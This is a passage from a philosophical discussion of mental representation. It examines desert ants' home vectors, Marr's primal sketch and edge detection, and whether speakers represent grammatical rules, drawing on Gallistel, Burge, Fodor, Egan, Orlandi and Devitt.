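The psychologist C. R. Gallistel used insect navigation as his main example in *Symbolic processes in the brain* (1998). In his view, a brain represents something when one of its processes has the same structure as some part of the world, and the animal's behaviour is adapted to the world because of this match. The home vector seems to be a clear case, because whenever the ant moves, the vector changes by an amount that corresponds to the distance and direction of the movement.

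The ant also has to keep the vector and combine it with new measurements. Its direction depends on its whole journey so far, unlike a knee-jerk reflex, which depends on a tap that has just happened. The ant uses the vector while the nest is out of sight and nothing there is affecting the ant.

Gallistel's account can also make sense of the ants' errors. Martin Müller and Rüdiger Wehner (1988) made ants walk to a feeder along a route with a bend in it. The ants then headed home at a slightly wrong angle, and the error varied systematically with the sharpness of the bend. They seem to combine their measurements by a method that is approximately right, since ants that were just confused would have gone wrong in all directions. We can explain the errors by working out what that method is.

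Storing a running total isn't enough to make something a representation. It also matters what the total is used for. The water level in a bath depends on everything that has flowed in and out, but it doesn't represent anything.

### Four conditions

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, tries to say what an inner state must do to function as a representation. He starts from ordinary maps and looks for mechanisms that work the same way without a reader. One of his examples, from Ramsey, is a driverless car on an S-shaped track. Inside the car, a rudder slides along an S-shaped groove and turns the steering wheel. The car gets through because the groove has the same shape as the track.

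He proposes four conditions that he thinks are jointly sufficient for a mechanism to be representational. He doesn't claim that each is necessary.

**Structural resemblance** requires the vehicle's parts to be related to one another in the same way as the parts of what it represents, as in Ramsey's structural models. The match can be partial, but the mechanism's success must depend on it. An ant's home vector has little structure at any one moment, since two numbers specify it. But its possible values match the places where the ant could be. The values for two places 10 m apart differ by an amount that corresponds to 10 m, and the ant would get lost if they didn't. The home vector therefore meets the condition if we are allowed to compare ranges of values. Morgan's worry about receptors applies here, because a thermometer's possible states match the possible temperatures in the same way.

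The vehicle has to guide action, which means some other part of the mechanism must use it to do something that depends on the outside world. The ant's steering system uses it to walk home. When the vehicle doesn't match the actual distance, as with the ants on stilts, the ant looks for its nest in the wrong place.

**Decouplability.** A key must match the shape of its lock to open it, but we wouldn't say that the key represents the lock. Gładziejewski therefore requires that the vehicle can guide action when neither it nor the part of the system that uses it is in causal contact with what it represents. He calls this weak decoupling. The home vector meets this requirement because the nest has no effect on the ant's steering while the ant is out in the desert. Strong decoupling requires that the whole system be out of contact with what is represented. An ant far from its nest seems to meet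 this definition too, but Gładziejewski's example is a car that tries out routes on an internal model before it moves, and the experiments described here give no sign that ants do this.

**Error detection.** The mechanism must be able to detect that the representation is wrong, if only by detecting that an action has failed. This is the hardest condition to apply to the ant. According to *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, small inaccuracies in the compass, the odometer or the summing can leave an ant well away from its nest when the home vector runs out. The ant then searches until it finds the entrance, so its behaviour does depend on whether the vector has brought it home. But if someone has carried the ant 20 m to one side, it keeps centring its search on the wrong place, which suggests that it responds to not having arrived without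 working out that its vector was wrong.

Gładziejewski would probably accept this, since he says the detector can be a simple device that makes the mechanism sensitive to failure and needn't represent the error. If so, the ant meets all four conditions, though it barely meets the last.

### Crumpled shirts and paramecia

Fodor wanted a more demanding test. He believed in mental representations, but critics said his theory gave him no principled reason to deny them to very simple things. According to Silvers's summary in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope* (1989), Fodor accepted that if the critics were right, he had no good reason to deny them even to paper clips. Fodor replied in "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986). A paramecium is a single-celled creature that swims away from bright light.

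Fodor's reply distinguishes two kinds of properties. Some, such as the intensity of light, figure in laws of nature, and things behave as they do because they have them. Fodor calls the others "nonnomic". Being a crumpled shirt is nonnomic because there are no laws about crumpled shirts as such. People can still respond to nonnomic properties, as when someone sees a crumpled shirt and irons it. According to Fodor, our senses respond to lawful properties, such as patterns of light, and we infer from these that we are looking at a crumpled shirt. What we do then depends on how we represent the thing. A paramecium responds only to lawful properties, so we need not say that it represents anything.

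Campbell (1990), in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind*, reads Fodor as holding that a creature has representations if and only if it can respond selectively to nonnomic properties. He notes that Pylyshyn seems to make the same claim about people who call for help when they see an accident.

Being 50 m from a particular nest looks like a nonnomic property, since one of Fodor's examples is being a certain distance from the Eiffel Tower. But does the ant respond to its distance from the nest, or only to its leg movements and the light from the sky?

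Fodor suggested some signs to look for. One is that the behaviour correlates more closely with the nonnomic property than with any particular set of lawful ones. The ant fits this well, because countless different sequences of steps and turns lead to the same place, and an ant should run home in much the same way after any of them. Another sign is that other creatures in the same surroundings behave differently. An ant from another nest, on the same spot under the same sky, would run in another direction. A third sign is that the creature says what it sees, which an ant cannot do.

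If someone moves the ant, it still runs 50 m, although its nest is no longer 50 m away. Fodor could say that the ant misrepresents where it is, but a critic could say that it was only ever responding to the sum of its own movements. Campbell argues that we can't decide between such descriptions unless we already know whether the inner state is a representation, so we can't use the criterion to find out. He adds that the nonnomic property may not be needed to explain the behaviour, since someone fooled by a film stunt makes the same call for help. Silvers also found Fodor's arguments inconclusive, because of counterexamples.

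### Burge on perception and registration

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge distinguishes perception from "sensory registration". A creature registers something when one of its states reliably depends on that thing and has the function of doing so. A paramecium, for example, registers light. Burge thinks we can explain what such states do by describing their causes and functions, and that calling them accurate or inaccurate adds nothing to the explanation.

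For Burge, representation starts with perception, and perception requires constancies. A perceptual constancy is a capacity to represent a feature of the world as the same even when sensory stimulation changes. A sheet of paper looks white at noon and in a dim room, although it sends far more light to the eye at noon. A friend who walks away doesn't seem to shrink. Schwarz explains in a summary of the book that a perceiver also needs a suitable causal relation to the object, but doesn't need language or a definition of what it perceives.

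Burge doesn't think path integration meets this standard. An ant might perceive things in other ways, for example when it uses landmarks. But he thinks we can explain path integration with only states that register direction and movement, and a process that combines them. On this view, an ant on stilts fails to get home without having represented anything falsely.

An experiment with hills makes the distinction harder to draw. In 2001, Sandra Wohlgemuth, Bernhard Ronacher and Wehner trained ants to reach a feeder by climbing over a series of steep artificial hills. When tested on flat ground, the ants ran roughly the horizontal distance to the nest instead of the longer distance they had walked. So an ant can estimate the same distance from very different sequences of steps, depending on the slope, which looks somewhat like a perceptual constancy.

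Burge could reply that the ant only uses one bodily signal to correct another. It doesn't pick out an object in its surroundings, as we do when we see a friend. This seems a good reason to deny that the ant *perceives* how far away the nest is. To deny that the ant *represents* the distance, we would also have to agree with Burge that representation has to start with perception, and the ant is one of the cases that make this doubtful.

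### The home vector in the brain

Most of the evidence about the circuits involved is more recent than Burge's book and concerns the central complex, a region in the middle of the insect brain. In 2015, Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman reported that as a fruit fly turns, a patch of activity moves around a ring-shaped part of this region like a compass needle, even in the dark.

Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017), in *An Anatomically Constrained Model for Path Integration in the Bee Brain*, recorded from bee neurons that respond to direction and speed, and proposed a circuit that could store a home vector. In their model, different groups of cells stand for different compass directions. A vector of length r and direction θ can be stored by giving the group for direction φ an activity, above or below some baseline, of

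r × cos(φ − θ)

The circuit can then add vectors by adding the activity in each group separately. For the journey of 30 m east and 40 m north, the group for east ends up with 30, the group for north with 40, and the group for northeast with about 21 + 28 = 49. A single 50 m walk straight to the same point would produce the same pattern.

Experiments on flies support parts of this picture. In *Building an allocentric travelling direction signal via vector computation*, Lyu, Abbott and Maimon (2022) found neurons that add vectors in this way to compute the fly's direction of travel, which can differ from the direction it is facing. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) stimulated neurons that carry the fly's goal direction, and the fly turned to walk in the direction the researchers had chosen. By the standards of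 Baker and colleagues, this is evidence that the fly uses the state. However, the goal in this experiment was only a direction, while a home vector also includes a distance.

The most direct evidence from ants comes from cooling them. In *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory* (2022), Pisokas, Rössler and colleagues caught ants away from their nest and chilled them until they were unconscious. When the ants recovered, they still set off in the right direction but didn't run far enough. We'd expect this if the cold weakened every part of the stored pattern in the same proportion. If (−30, −40) shrinks to (−15, −20), it still points towards the nest, but the distance falls from 50 m to 25 m. If the ant stored direction and distance separately, we'd have no particular reason to expect the direction to survive.

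### Applying the Razor

We could describe all this without mentioning content. Leg movements and light from the sky change the activity of certain cells, and the activity persists. Other cells turn the ant one way or the other until the activity has the right pattern, and the ant walks. When the activity falls to its baseline, the ant starts to search. With enough detail, this description would predict every run in the experiments, including those on stilts and after cooling.

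Ants usually get home because a stored pattern normally matches the direction and distance of the nest. When it doesn't match, we can predict from the size of the mismatch how far from the nest the ant will end up. To explain this, we have to relate the pattern to the nest, which isn't affecting the ant at the time. We also need that relation to say what different insects have in common. Honeybees measure distance mainly by how the scene moves past their eyes, and desert ants mainly by their strides, but both get home because they have stored a vector that matches the way back.

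Burge can accept all this and still say that the match is just a useful correlation that natural selection favoured. But the home vector is a better candidate for a representation than a simple detector is, because it does a job that a map could do, its match with the nest's position helps explain the ant's success, and it can be wrong by a measurable amount. The vector might represent metres or strides, but if someone carries an ant 20 m to one side, the ant is wrong about where its nest is on any interpretation that explains how ants get home.

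The Razor is more useful against larger claims about the ant. The circuit can add vectors without containing a statement of the rule for adding them, just as a bee may follow a rule in its dance without representing the rule. These experiments also give us no reason to posit a map of the desert in the ant's head. If the ant had one and could find its own position on it, it wouldn't have to search 20 m from home.

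## The primal sketch in Marr's theory of vision

We can observe the effect of an ant's home vector when the ant walks home. But most of the states scientists posit inside the visual system affect only the next stage of processing, and the viewer never notices them. The neuroscientist David Marr described vision as a series of such states and called them all representations. The primal sketch is the first one the visual system has to build.

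Marr (1982), in *Vision*, starts with the image on the retina, which he treats as a grid of numbers giving the brightness at each point. Three further stages follow:

1. The primal sketch describes the places where brightness changes across the image, and the way these places are arranged.
2. The 2½-D sketch describes how far away the visible surfaces are and which way they slope, from where the viewer is standing.
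3. The 3-D model describes an object's shape in a way that doesn't depend on the viewpoint, so that the viewer can recognise a bucket from above as well as from the side.

Vision needs several stages because the brightness of a point depends on the shape of the surface, how much light it reflects, the lighting, and the position of the viewer. A dark patch on a wall may be paint, a shadow or a hollow, and we can't tell which from the brightness alone. Marr thought the visual system could separate these causes only gradually, beginning with whatever it could get directly from the image.

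### Finding an edge in a row of numbers

Suppose six neighbouring points in the image have these brightness values:

10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50

The edge is obviously between the third and the fourth. A machine can find it by subtracting each number from the next one, and then doing the same with the results:

first differences: 0, 0, 40, 0, 0

second differences: 0, 40, −40, 0

The second differences go from positive to negative exactly where the brightness jumps. Marr calls this change of sign a zero-crossing. If the brightness rises steadily, as in 10, 20, 30, 40, the second differences are all zero and the sign never changes, so gentle shading doesn't produce an edge.

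Real images are less tidy. A little random variation might turn the row into this:

row: 10, 12, 10, 50, 48, 50

second differences: −4, 42, −42, 4

Now the sign changes three times, although there is still only one edge worth finding. Marr's remedy is to blur the image first. A simple way to blur the row is to replace each number with an average that gives half the weight to the number itself and a quarter to each neighbour (assuming that the row continues with 10s on the left and 50s on the right):

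blurred row: 10.5, 11, 20.5, 39.5, 49, 49.5

second differences: 9, 9.5, −9.5, −9

The two spurious zero-crossings have gone, and the one that remains is in the right place.

For a whole image I, Marr and his colleague Ellen Hildreth used the formula

∇²(G ∗ I)

Here G ∗ I is the image after blurring with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights, and ∇² adds the second derivative across the image to the second derivative down it. The sum doesn't depend on the grid's orientation, so a single filter can find edges at every angle. With first derivatives, the system would have to measure changes in two directions, combine them, and search for the peaks.

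Some cells in the retina roughly perform this calculation. Light in the middle of the small area each cell responds to excites it, and light around the middle inhibits it. Other cells do the reverse. Marr suggested that a cell further along could detect a zero-crossing by firing only when neighbouring cells of both kinds were active. Such a circuit would embody the formula, in Devitt's sense, without containing a statement of it.

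### Edges, bars and blobs

The right amount of blurring depends on the feature to be detected. A narrow filter can detect single hairs on a cat, while a broad one blurs out the hairs but detects the soft edge of the cat's shadow. Marr therefore supposed that the visual system uses filters of several sizes at once and must then combine the sets of zero-crossings they produce.

Up to this point Marr avoids the word "edge". An edge is normally something physical, like the end of a table, and so far we have only found places where a calculated number changes sign. He justifies the word by pointing out that most things that change the brightness of an image, such as creases, scratches, contours and shadows, are in a definite place, rather than spreading out over an area and adding together as ripples do. So if a crease produces a zero-crossing in a narrow filter, it should also produce one at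 the same place in broader filters, unless something nearby interferes.

Under what Marr called the spatial coincidence assumption, zero-crossings that have the same position and orientation in filters of neighbouring sizes indicate a single physical change. The change may be in how much light a surface reflects, the lighting, depth, or the slope of the surface. The visual system therefore needs at least two filters of different sizes to identify any physical change.

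A narrow filter finds both sides of a thin wire, but a broad one blurs them together. The system must therefore detect pairs of zero-crossings that lie close together, which it records as bars. It also records small closed outlines as blobs and marks the places where a line stops or turns sharply. Marr calls the result the raw primal sketch. In a computer program based on the theory, the sketch was a list of items, each with a few numbers attached, such as an edge with position (184, 23), orientation 128, contrast −25, length 25 and width 4.

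Other processes then group these items into larger ones to produce the full primal sketch. Marr's evidence for grouping comes from what people can see in simple drawings. One drawing shows a row of items, including a blob, a small cluster of dots and the end of a bar, and we notice immediately that they lie on a line. It's hard to see how we could do this unless the visual system marked the position of each item in the same way, whatever the item was made of.

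Another drawing overlays a random scatter of dots with a slightly rotated copy, and people see a swirl. They still see this kind of pattern when one set is made of small squares and the other of little groups of four dots, but not when one is made of large squares and the other of tiny dots. If three sets overlap and one is much brighter than the others, people see the pattern that the two dimmer sets make together. Marr concluded that the visual system compares the properties of separate items rather than just measuring the light with filters.

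### The image, the scene or a number?

Marr gives two accounts of what the primal sketch is about. When he introduces his stages, he says it makes explicit the brightness changes in the two-dimensional image. *Implementation of a Theory of Edge Detection*, a report on a computer version of the theory, describes the raw primal sketch in the same way. But Marr also writes that its elements are the first ones likely to correspond directly to something physical, and that "the visual system tries to deal only with physical things". A third possibility is that a zero-crossing, being a mathematical feature, is about nothing except numbers.

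These answers disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose the visual system marks an edge at some point. The cause might be the edge of a shadow on a plain white wall, a speck floating inside the eye that casts a shadow on the retina, light receptors firing at random, or a misfire in the cells that do the calculation while the receptors work properly.

| If the state means | Shadow on a wall | Speck in the eye | Receptors misfire | Calculation misfires |
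|---|---|---|---|---|
| an object ends here | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| something in the scene changes here | correct | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| the light on the retina changes here | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| the second derivative of the signal changes sign here | correct | correct | correct | wrong |

The first row requires too much of the primal sketch, because Marr leaves distinguishing shadows from objects to later stages. The second row fits his coincidence rule best. Its content is a disjunction, since the change can be in reflectance, lighting, depth or slope, but it avoids the defect of "fly or pellet" because it lists only physical changes in the scene. It excludes specks and misfiring receptors, even though they sometimes have the same effect.

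L. D. Harmon's picture of Abraham Lincoln, which consists of large, uniform grey squares, gives us a reason to prefer the second row to the third. People looking at it normally see only the squares, and however hard they try, they cannot see Lincoln without squinting or defocusing. Marr explains that the broad filters respond to the face all along, but the visual system treats their output as a blurred version of the squares that the narrow filters detect. When Harmon and Bela Julesz removed the middle range of detail from the picture, the coarse and fine patterns no longer seemed related, and people saw Lincoln behind a grid.

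The picture of Lincoln is flat, with no grid in front of him, so the sketch contains a mistake if it is about the scene. The coincidence rule explains why people make this particular mistake, since the visual system treats unrelated zero-crossings as the effects of two different things. If the sketch is only about light on the retina, it contains no mistake, because both the coarse and the fine changes are in the image.

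The way the visual system uses edges supports the same reading. To judge depth, the visual system has to match items in one eye's image with items in the other's. Marr points out that the laws of physics guarantee a match only for items that correspond to something with a definite place in space, and a brightness value at a single point doesn't. For example, a highlight on a glossy vase sits on a slightly different part of the vase for each eye. If the visual system matches the two highlights as it would match a painted spot, it will get the depth wrong, even though it has registered both images perfectly.

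The primal sketch contains no information about the scene that the image lacked, but it puts that information in a different format. Marr compares this change to rewriting XXXVII as 100101, which makes the number's binary digits explicit. We would have to intervene on the sketch to show that later stages of vision use the new format.

### Shadows and cracks

In 1986, Tyler Burge used Marr's theory to argue against individualism in psychology. He defines individualism as the view that there is no deep connection between the kinds of mental states someone has and the sort of environment they live in (quoted in Egan, *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*).

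Burge imagines a woman whose visual system goes into a certain state when she looks at small, thin shadows on a surface. Very occasionally, a crack of the same size and shape puts her into the same state, and she mistakes it for a shadow. He then imagines that she had grown up in a world without such shadows, where the laws of optics were different and cracks sent her eyes exactly the same patterns of light as she received in the first world. Her body and brain would have the same physical history, but Burge thinks that her state would represent cracks in this world, and that she would be seeing them correctly.

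If so, the content of a visual state depends on what normally causes it in the viewer's environment, and two people whose brains are exactly alike can see different things. Burge thought that Marr's theory already worked this way. Marr wanted to explain how we see what is in front of us, so he decided what each state represented by asking what usually produces it in our world. Putnam's Twin Earth argument relied on our intuitions about the word "water", whereas Burge claimed that a successful science classifies states by their relations to the environment.

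Gabriel Segal replied in "Seeing What Is Not There" (1989) that the state could have the same, more general content in both worlds. He invented the word "crackdow" for anything that is either a crack or a shadow of the right size and shape. A woman who sees a crackdow is right in either world, and a theory that gives her state this content doesn't need to appeal to differences outside her brain.

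Segal's content, "crackdow", resembles "small dark moving thing" in the debate about the frog, and it has the same drawback. When the woman in the first world sees a crack, her state is correct on this view, so its content can't explain why she took the crack for a shadow. She can still be wrong if there is no mark at all. For the primal sketch, Segal's proposal seems closer to Marr's theory than Burge's does, because the sketch contains edges, bars and blobs and doesn't yet distinguish a shadow from a crack. Burge's argument is stronger when we apply it to what the woman finally sees, because we see some dark lines as shadows and others as cracks, and "crackdow" doesn't capture that difference.

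In *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, Egan objected to Burge on different grounds. She could agree that we would describe the woman as seeing shadows in one world and cracks in the other, but she denied that Marr's theory classifies states by these descriptions. In her view, the theory is concerned with the mathematical function that the visual system computes, which is the same in both worlds.

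Burge later became more cautious about the earliest stages. In his 1986 argument, he had largely accepted Marr's use of the word "representation" without question. By the standard of *Origins of Objectivity*, a zero-crossing only registers a change in brightness, so it isn't a representation. A state that attributes an edge to a surface in front of the viewer would be a perception, and therefore a representation.

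It is hard to say whether the raw primal sketch counts as a mental representation. The visual system compares the outputs of its filters to separate changes in light intensity that probably have a single physical cause from those that don't, and in this respect it does more than register the light. But the contrast value attached to each edge still varies with the lighting, whereas a perception of the surface's colour shouldn't.

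### Orlandi on the states before perception

In *The Innocent Eye* (2014), the philosopher Nico Orlandi accepts that what we finally see is a representation but, unlike Marr, denies that the states leading up to it are representations. On this view, brightness changes lead to states that respond to edges because brightness changes usually come from edges in our environment, and evolution and experience have wired the visual system accordingly. Orlandi holds that we can explain why vision works by studying the statistics of natural scenes, without assuming that the visual system starts from a description of the image and infers what caused it.

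Orlandi claims that the intermediate states only track what is currently affecting the eye, but doesn't deny that they exist or have functions. A representation has to be able to decouple from its usual cause and stand in for something absent, as the home vector does. A zero-crossing disappears as soon as the light changes, and seems to do no more than a receptor does in Ramsey's challenge. It would therefore fail the test of explanatory role, since we can fully describe what it does in terms of its causes and effects.

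One objection is that the visual system sometimes marks edges where the image contains none, which looks like a case of absence. If we cut a wedge out of each of three black discs and arrange them so that the gaps face one another, people see a white triangle with sharp sides that cross blank paper. Marr took such "subjective contours" as a sign that the visual system makes changes in depth explicit even where it has no direct evidence of them. Shimon Ullman, a former student of Marr's who wrote a foreword to the 2010 edition of the book, notes that cells in V2, an early visual area, respond to these contours.

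Orlandi could reply that the cells are responding to something present, the discs, as dependably as other cells respond to a printed line. That seems right about the causes. But the printed line and the three discs have very little in common as patterns of light. They are alike in that each would normally come from a boundary at that place, and we would mention this if we wanted to explain what the cells are for.

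A second objection is that Orlandi's account doesn't clearly separate edges in the primal sketch from the finished perception. When we look at a cup on a table, the cup is there and affecting our eyes, so our perception isn't standing in for anything absent. If absence were required, seeing the cup wouldn't be a representation either. Orlandi requires only the *capacity* to be decoupled, which a perception has, since we can hallucinate a cup. But the visual system can also mark an edge when a speck drifts across the eye, so Orlandi has to say what more a perception can do. The most plausible answer is that we can use it in many ways, to reach for the cup, remember it or describe it, whereas only the rest of the visual system can use an edge in the primal sketch. This difference is real, but it may concern how useful a representation is rather than whether something is one.

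### Egan's mathematical function and its gloss

Egan (2020) deals with the question by dividing what scientists say about vision into two parts. *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the division with a device that adds. One mapping groups the device's physical states into types by what they do, and another assigns a number to each type. The device computes addition if the states we label 2 and 3 cause it to go into the state we label 5.

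The visual system can compute Marr's function in the same sense. When some of its cells are in the states we label 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, they cause others to go into the states we label 0, 40, −40, 0. Egan calls these numbers the system's mathematical content. What she calls the theory proper includes this content, the mechanism that computes the function, and the facts about what the mechanism's states normally correlate with in the environment. She thinks the theory proper is enough to explain how people see and why they sometimes fail to.

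Calling a state "edge" adds what Egan calls a gloss. A gloss links the mathematics to what we wanted to explain, how people see what is in front of them. It also helps us keep track of what the system is doing. Sometimes it is a placeholder for a theory that nobody has worked out yet. A scientist may label a structure EDGE, as Marr does, before she knows how the visual system computes it. But the state has no content apart from our reasons for describing it one way or another. If we want to know how the visual system helps someone walk around a room, we will probably say that the state represents edges. If we are studying the circuit, "change in light intensity" may be more useful.

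Egan's account still allows for error, because once we have settled on "edge" as the content, the state misrepresents if there is no edge there. She could accept any of the first three rows in the table above as a gloss, depending on the purpose, while the fourth belongs to the theory proper. But in her view the sketch doesn't really pass the test of explanatory role, because "content doesn't causally explain anything". She knows Ramsey would complain that she has explained representation away, and replies that good reductions often give that impression. Biochemists explained life without mentioning a vital force, and nobody now thinks they left something out.

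In her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan extends this account to everyday talk about beliefs and to perceptual experience. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises the account in three claims: we can treat a state as a representation without assuming any special relation between it and what it is about, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and our reasons for attributing a content are always partly practical.

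*Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi, 2026), a review of the book, describes how Egan explains the visual system's mathematical content. She compares the numbers in Marr's theory with the numbers on a thermometer. When we say that the water in a pan is at 20°C, we use a number to pick out a physical property of the water. We don't mean that the water has anything to do with the number 20. Orlandi wonders whether we should then call mathematical content "content" at all, since it seems to be only a way of describing the system.

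Orlandi makes other criticisms in the review, despite having argued that zero-crossings don't represent. Our inability to say exactly what a state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing, or that its content depends on our interests. How and where the mechanism works rules out many descriptions. Egan's second claim also assumes what she needs to prove. The auditory system may compute the same function on sounds as the visual system does on light, but it is disputed whether that makes their states the same *kind* of state. The same device can be an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and in what setting, and an engineer might reasonably call these different kinds of instrument.

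Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe Egan's two main commitments as "uneasy bedfellows". She is a realist about vehicles, which she thinks are as real as genes, and a pragmatist about their content. One reason for the unease is that scientists often use content to find the vehicles. In an example from the philosopher William Bechtel that Egan discusses, neuroscientists discovered "place cells" in rats by noticing that certain cells fired when the animal was in a particular place. The idea that these cells represent places then guided the search for the rest of the navigation system. Egan answers that this shows only that such ideas are useful for making discoveries, and that the scientists were trying to establish what makes the cells fire and how they affect the rat's behaviour.

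Egan's answer works for place cells and zero-crossings, but her claim that the choice of gloss depends on our purposes is less convincing for the raw primal sketch. The visual system treats zero-crossings differently depending on whether those from narrow and broad filters coincide. If the sketch were only about changes in the light, this comparison would be pointless, since those changes exist whether or not the filters agree. The comparison makes sense as a way of finding physical changes in the scene. Egan can include that fact in the part of her theory that deals with the environment and still decline to call it content. But then "something in the scene changes here" is a better description than "the light changes here" because of how the system works, not because of what interests us.

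### Are the assumptions of vision represented too?

Besides the coincidence rule, Marr builds other assumptions into his theory: that the visible world consists mostly of smooth surfaces, that marks made on a surface by the same process tend to look alike, and that the boundaries of objects are mostly continuous. All of these are claims about the world that can be false, and they can seem like beliefs held by the visual system.

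Pylyshyn resists this, as he did with the assumption that light comes from above. He contrasts the early stages of vision with Sherlock Holmes, who weighs each clue against what he believes about the crime and how criminals think. If Holmes learned that the butler had been in Paris all week, he would interpret a footprint differently. The assumptions of early vision are not cognitively penetrable in this way, and they play no part in any other thinking. Knowing that Harmon's Lincoln is a single flat picture does not help the viewer.

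Under the Razor, there is fairly clearly no need to say that the visual system represents these assumptions. To follow the coincidence rule, it needs only a mechanism that responds one way when zero-crossings from different filters line up and another way when they don't. It doesn't need a further state that means "physical changes are in definite places", and nobody has described what such a state would do. When the assumption fails, as it does with the altered picture of Lincoln, the mistake shows up in the viewer's description of the scene, and we don't need to posit a false belief about physics to explain it.

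The assumption about light is a harder case because the assumed direction can change. Wendy Adams, Erich Graf and Marc Ernst (2004) let people touch the shaded shapes they were looking at, and arranged the bumps and hollows to match light from a different direction. After some practice, people interpreted new shapes as though the light came from nearer that direction. Pylyshyn could say that touch and practice had retuned the architecture, since people hadn't reasoned their way to a new belief about the light. But something in the visual system must have changed to match the light's new direction, so the assumption about light is a better candidate for a representation than the assumption that surfaces are smooth. To decide whether it is one, we would have to know more about how it works, as with the kingfisher's angle.

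The states that the assumptions apply to can be represented even if the assumptions aren't. A machine can infer that John is married to Mary by following a rule that it doesn't represent, but it still needs symbols for the rule to work on. Pylyshyn makes the same distinction for the parser, whose rules may be built in even though the structures it produces are stored as symbols.

We therefore have to apply the Razor to the sketch separately, and the result depends on which part we consider. A single zero-crossing does little by itself. Marr thought that the visual system never relies on one alone and always uses supporting evidence from another filter, the other eye, or the movement of nearby parts of the image. We lose nothing by treating zero-crossings as steps in a calculation, like the 40 and −40 in the row of numbers, without giving them any content about the world.

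The edges, bars and blobs are harder to do without. Several processes seem to use them, including those that judge depth and those that group marks into patterns. Without them, we would need a separate explanation of why people can see a blob, a cluster of dots and the end of a bar as parts of one line, and another for each new combination of marks. This is the same kind of regularity that justified positing beliefs in the case of the emergency call, on a much smaller scale. It supports a modest content, such as "something in the scene changes here", but not "shadow", "crack" or "table".

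The case would be stronger if we knew where these items are in the brain. Ullman writes that the visual areas V1 and V2 are plausible places for the primal sketch, but that many neuroscientists still describe V1 as a set of filters. Marr's work had helped to show that single cells there can't detect edges reliably. Signals from higher areas also affect V1 more than Marr supposed. In 2009, Ullman thought that a full understanding of what V1 and V2 compute was almost as far away as it had been thirty years earlier.

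## Grammatical rules and parse trees in the mind

In Marr's theory of vision, the system can have assumptions about surfaces built into it and still represent the edges it finds. Philosophers disagree about whether something similar is true of language, with grammatical rules as the built-in part. Take the sentence "The spy saw the cop with the binoculars." Either the spy or the cop could have the binoculars, and linguists explain the two meanings by two ways of grouping the words:

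The spy saw (the cop) (with the binoculars).

The spy saw ((the cop) (with the binoculars)).

In the second grouping, "the cop with the binoculars" is a single phrase. Linguists usually draw such groupings as trees, with the sentence at the top and the words at the bottom, and call working out the tree "parsing". A grammar is a set of rules that determines which trees a language allows. One English rule lets a noun phrase like "the cop" combine with a phrase like "with the binoculars" to make a bigger noun phrase.

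A hearer might represent a sentence's parse tree for as long as it takes her to understand the sentence. She might also have a lasting representation of the grammatical rules. She could represent the tree without representing the rules.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made famous the claim that speakers mentally represent grammatical rules, writing that knowing a language involves "internal representation of a generative procedure". Dupre, in a review of the philosopher Georges Rey's book *Representation of Language*, gives the example "Who did Caoimhe hear the rumour that is on drugs?" English speakers can guess what this is meant to ask and can hear that it is wrong, but hardly any can explain why. Rey calls such sentences "WhyNots". Nobody teaches children to avoid them, which makes it appealing to think that speakers know a rule they can't state.

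### Chess moves and chess players

Devitt calls this the Representational Thesis. His main objection to it, in a chapter of *Epistemology of Language* (2003), edited by Barber, starts with a blacksmith who makes horseshoes. We can study the horseshoes or the blacksmith's skill, which is some state of his brain and body. Each study may help with the other, but a description of the horseshoes isn't a description of the blacksmith.

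Unlike horseshoes, chess moves are defined by rules. A bishop moves only diagonally, so pushing it straight ahead isn't a chess move. Devitt calls such rules structure rules, as distinct from processing rules, which govern what goes on in a player's head when she chooses a move. A player can always move her bishop legally without going through the step "this is a bishop, so it moves diagonally".

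In a machine that does logic, the structure rules and the processing rules don't overlap. One structure rule is that if P and Q are formulas, "P and Q" is a formula too. One processing rule is that the machine may derive "P" from "P and Q". Everything the machine prints is a formula, but the machine never applies the rules that define formulas.

Devitt holds that processing rules only have to "respect" the structure rules, meaning they must produce the right outputs, apart from slips. A system might do this by representing the structure rules, by embodying them as a mechanical calculator embodies the rules of arithmetic in its gears, or in some quite different way.

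Devitt thinks linguists are in the same position as von Frisch, who worked out what a bee's dance indicates without learning how the bee produces it. Linguists mostly collect evidence about which sentences speakers accept and how they understand them, and this can show that a grammar is true of English sentences. It follows that English speakers respect the grammar, but not that they represent it or even embody it.

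This leaves open whether speakers represent the rules. Devitt doubts that they do because of the Razor, since he thinks no evidence about speakers requires us to say that they do.

He also doubted that a bee could represent the position of the food, the point on the horizon below the sun, and the angles. The work on home vectors seems to weaken that doubt, though a bee could store a direction without representing the rule.

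In his 2006 book, Devitt added the practical objection that hearers would have to search through far too many possible trees if they checked each sentence against a stored grammar. If every phrase has exactly two parts, there are 1,767,263,190 ways to group a string of 20 words.

Pereplyotchik (2011), in *Psychological and Computational Models of Language Comprehension*, replies that programmers solved this problem long ago. One standard method records what kinds of phrase each stretch of neighbouring words could be, starting with the shortest stretches. For a longer stretch, the program looks up its earlier answers for the parts. A string of 20 words has only 210 such stretches, and the program never has to list the possible trees one by one. This answers the objection about searching, but it shows only that a hearer *could* use a stored grammar.

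### Pylyshyn's middle position

In his 1988 talk, Pylyshyn complained that Chomsky had never made clear what "internalising" a rule means. Planets also conform to rules, but nobody thinks they consult those rules. He distinguished several claims a linguist might be making about a set of rules.

The weakest claim about grammatical rules is that, as a whole, they correctly describe what speakers do. A stronger claim is that each rule corresponds to something separate in the speaker's head. It would then matter whether a grammar had thirty rules or forty, even if both versions allowed the same sentences. Pylyshyn saw some reason to believe the stronger claim. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince had argued, for instance, that separate rules compete to produce "breaked" and "broke".

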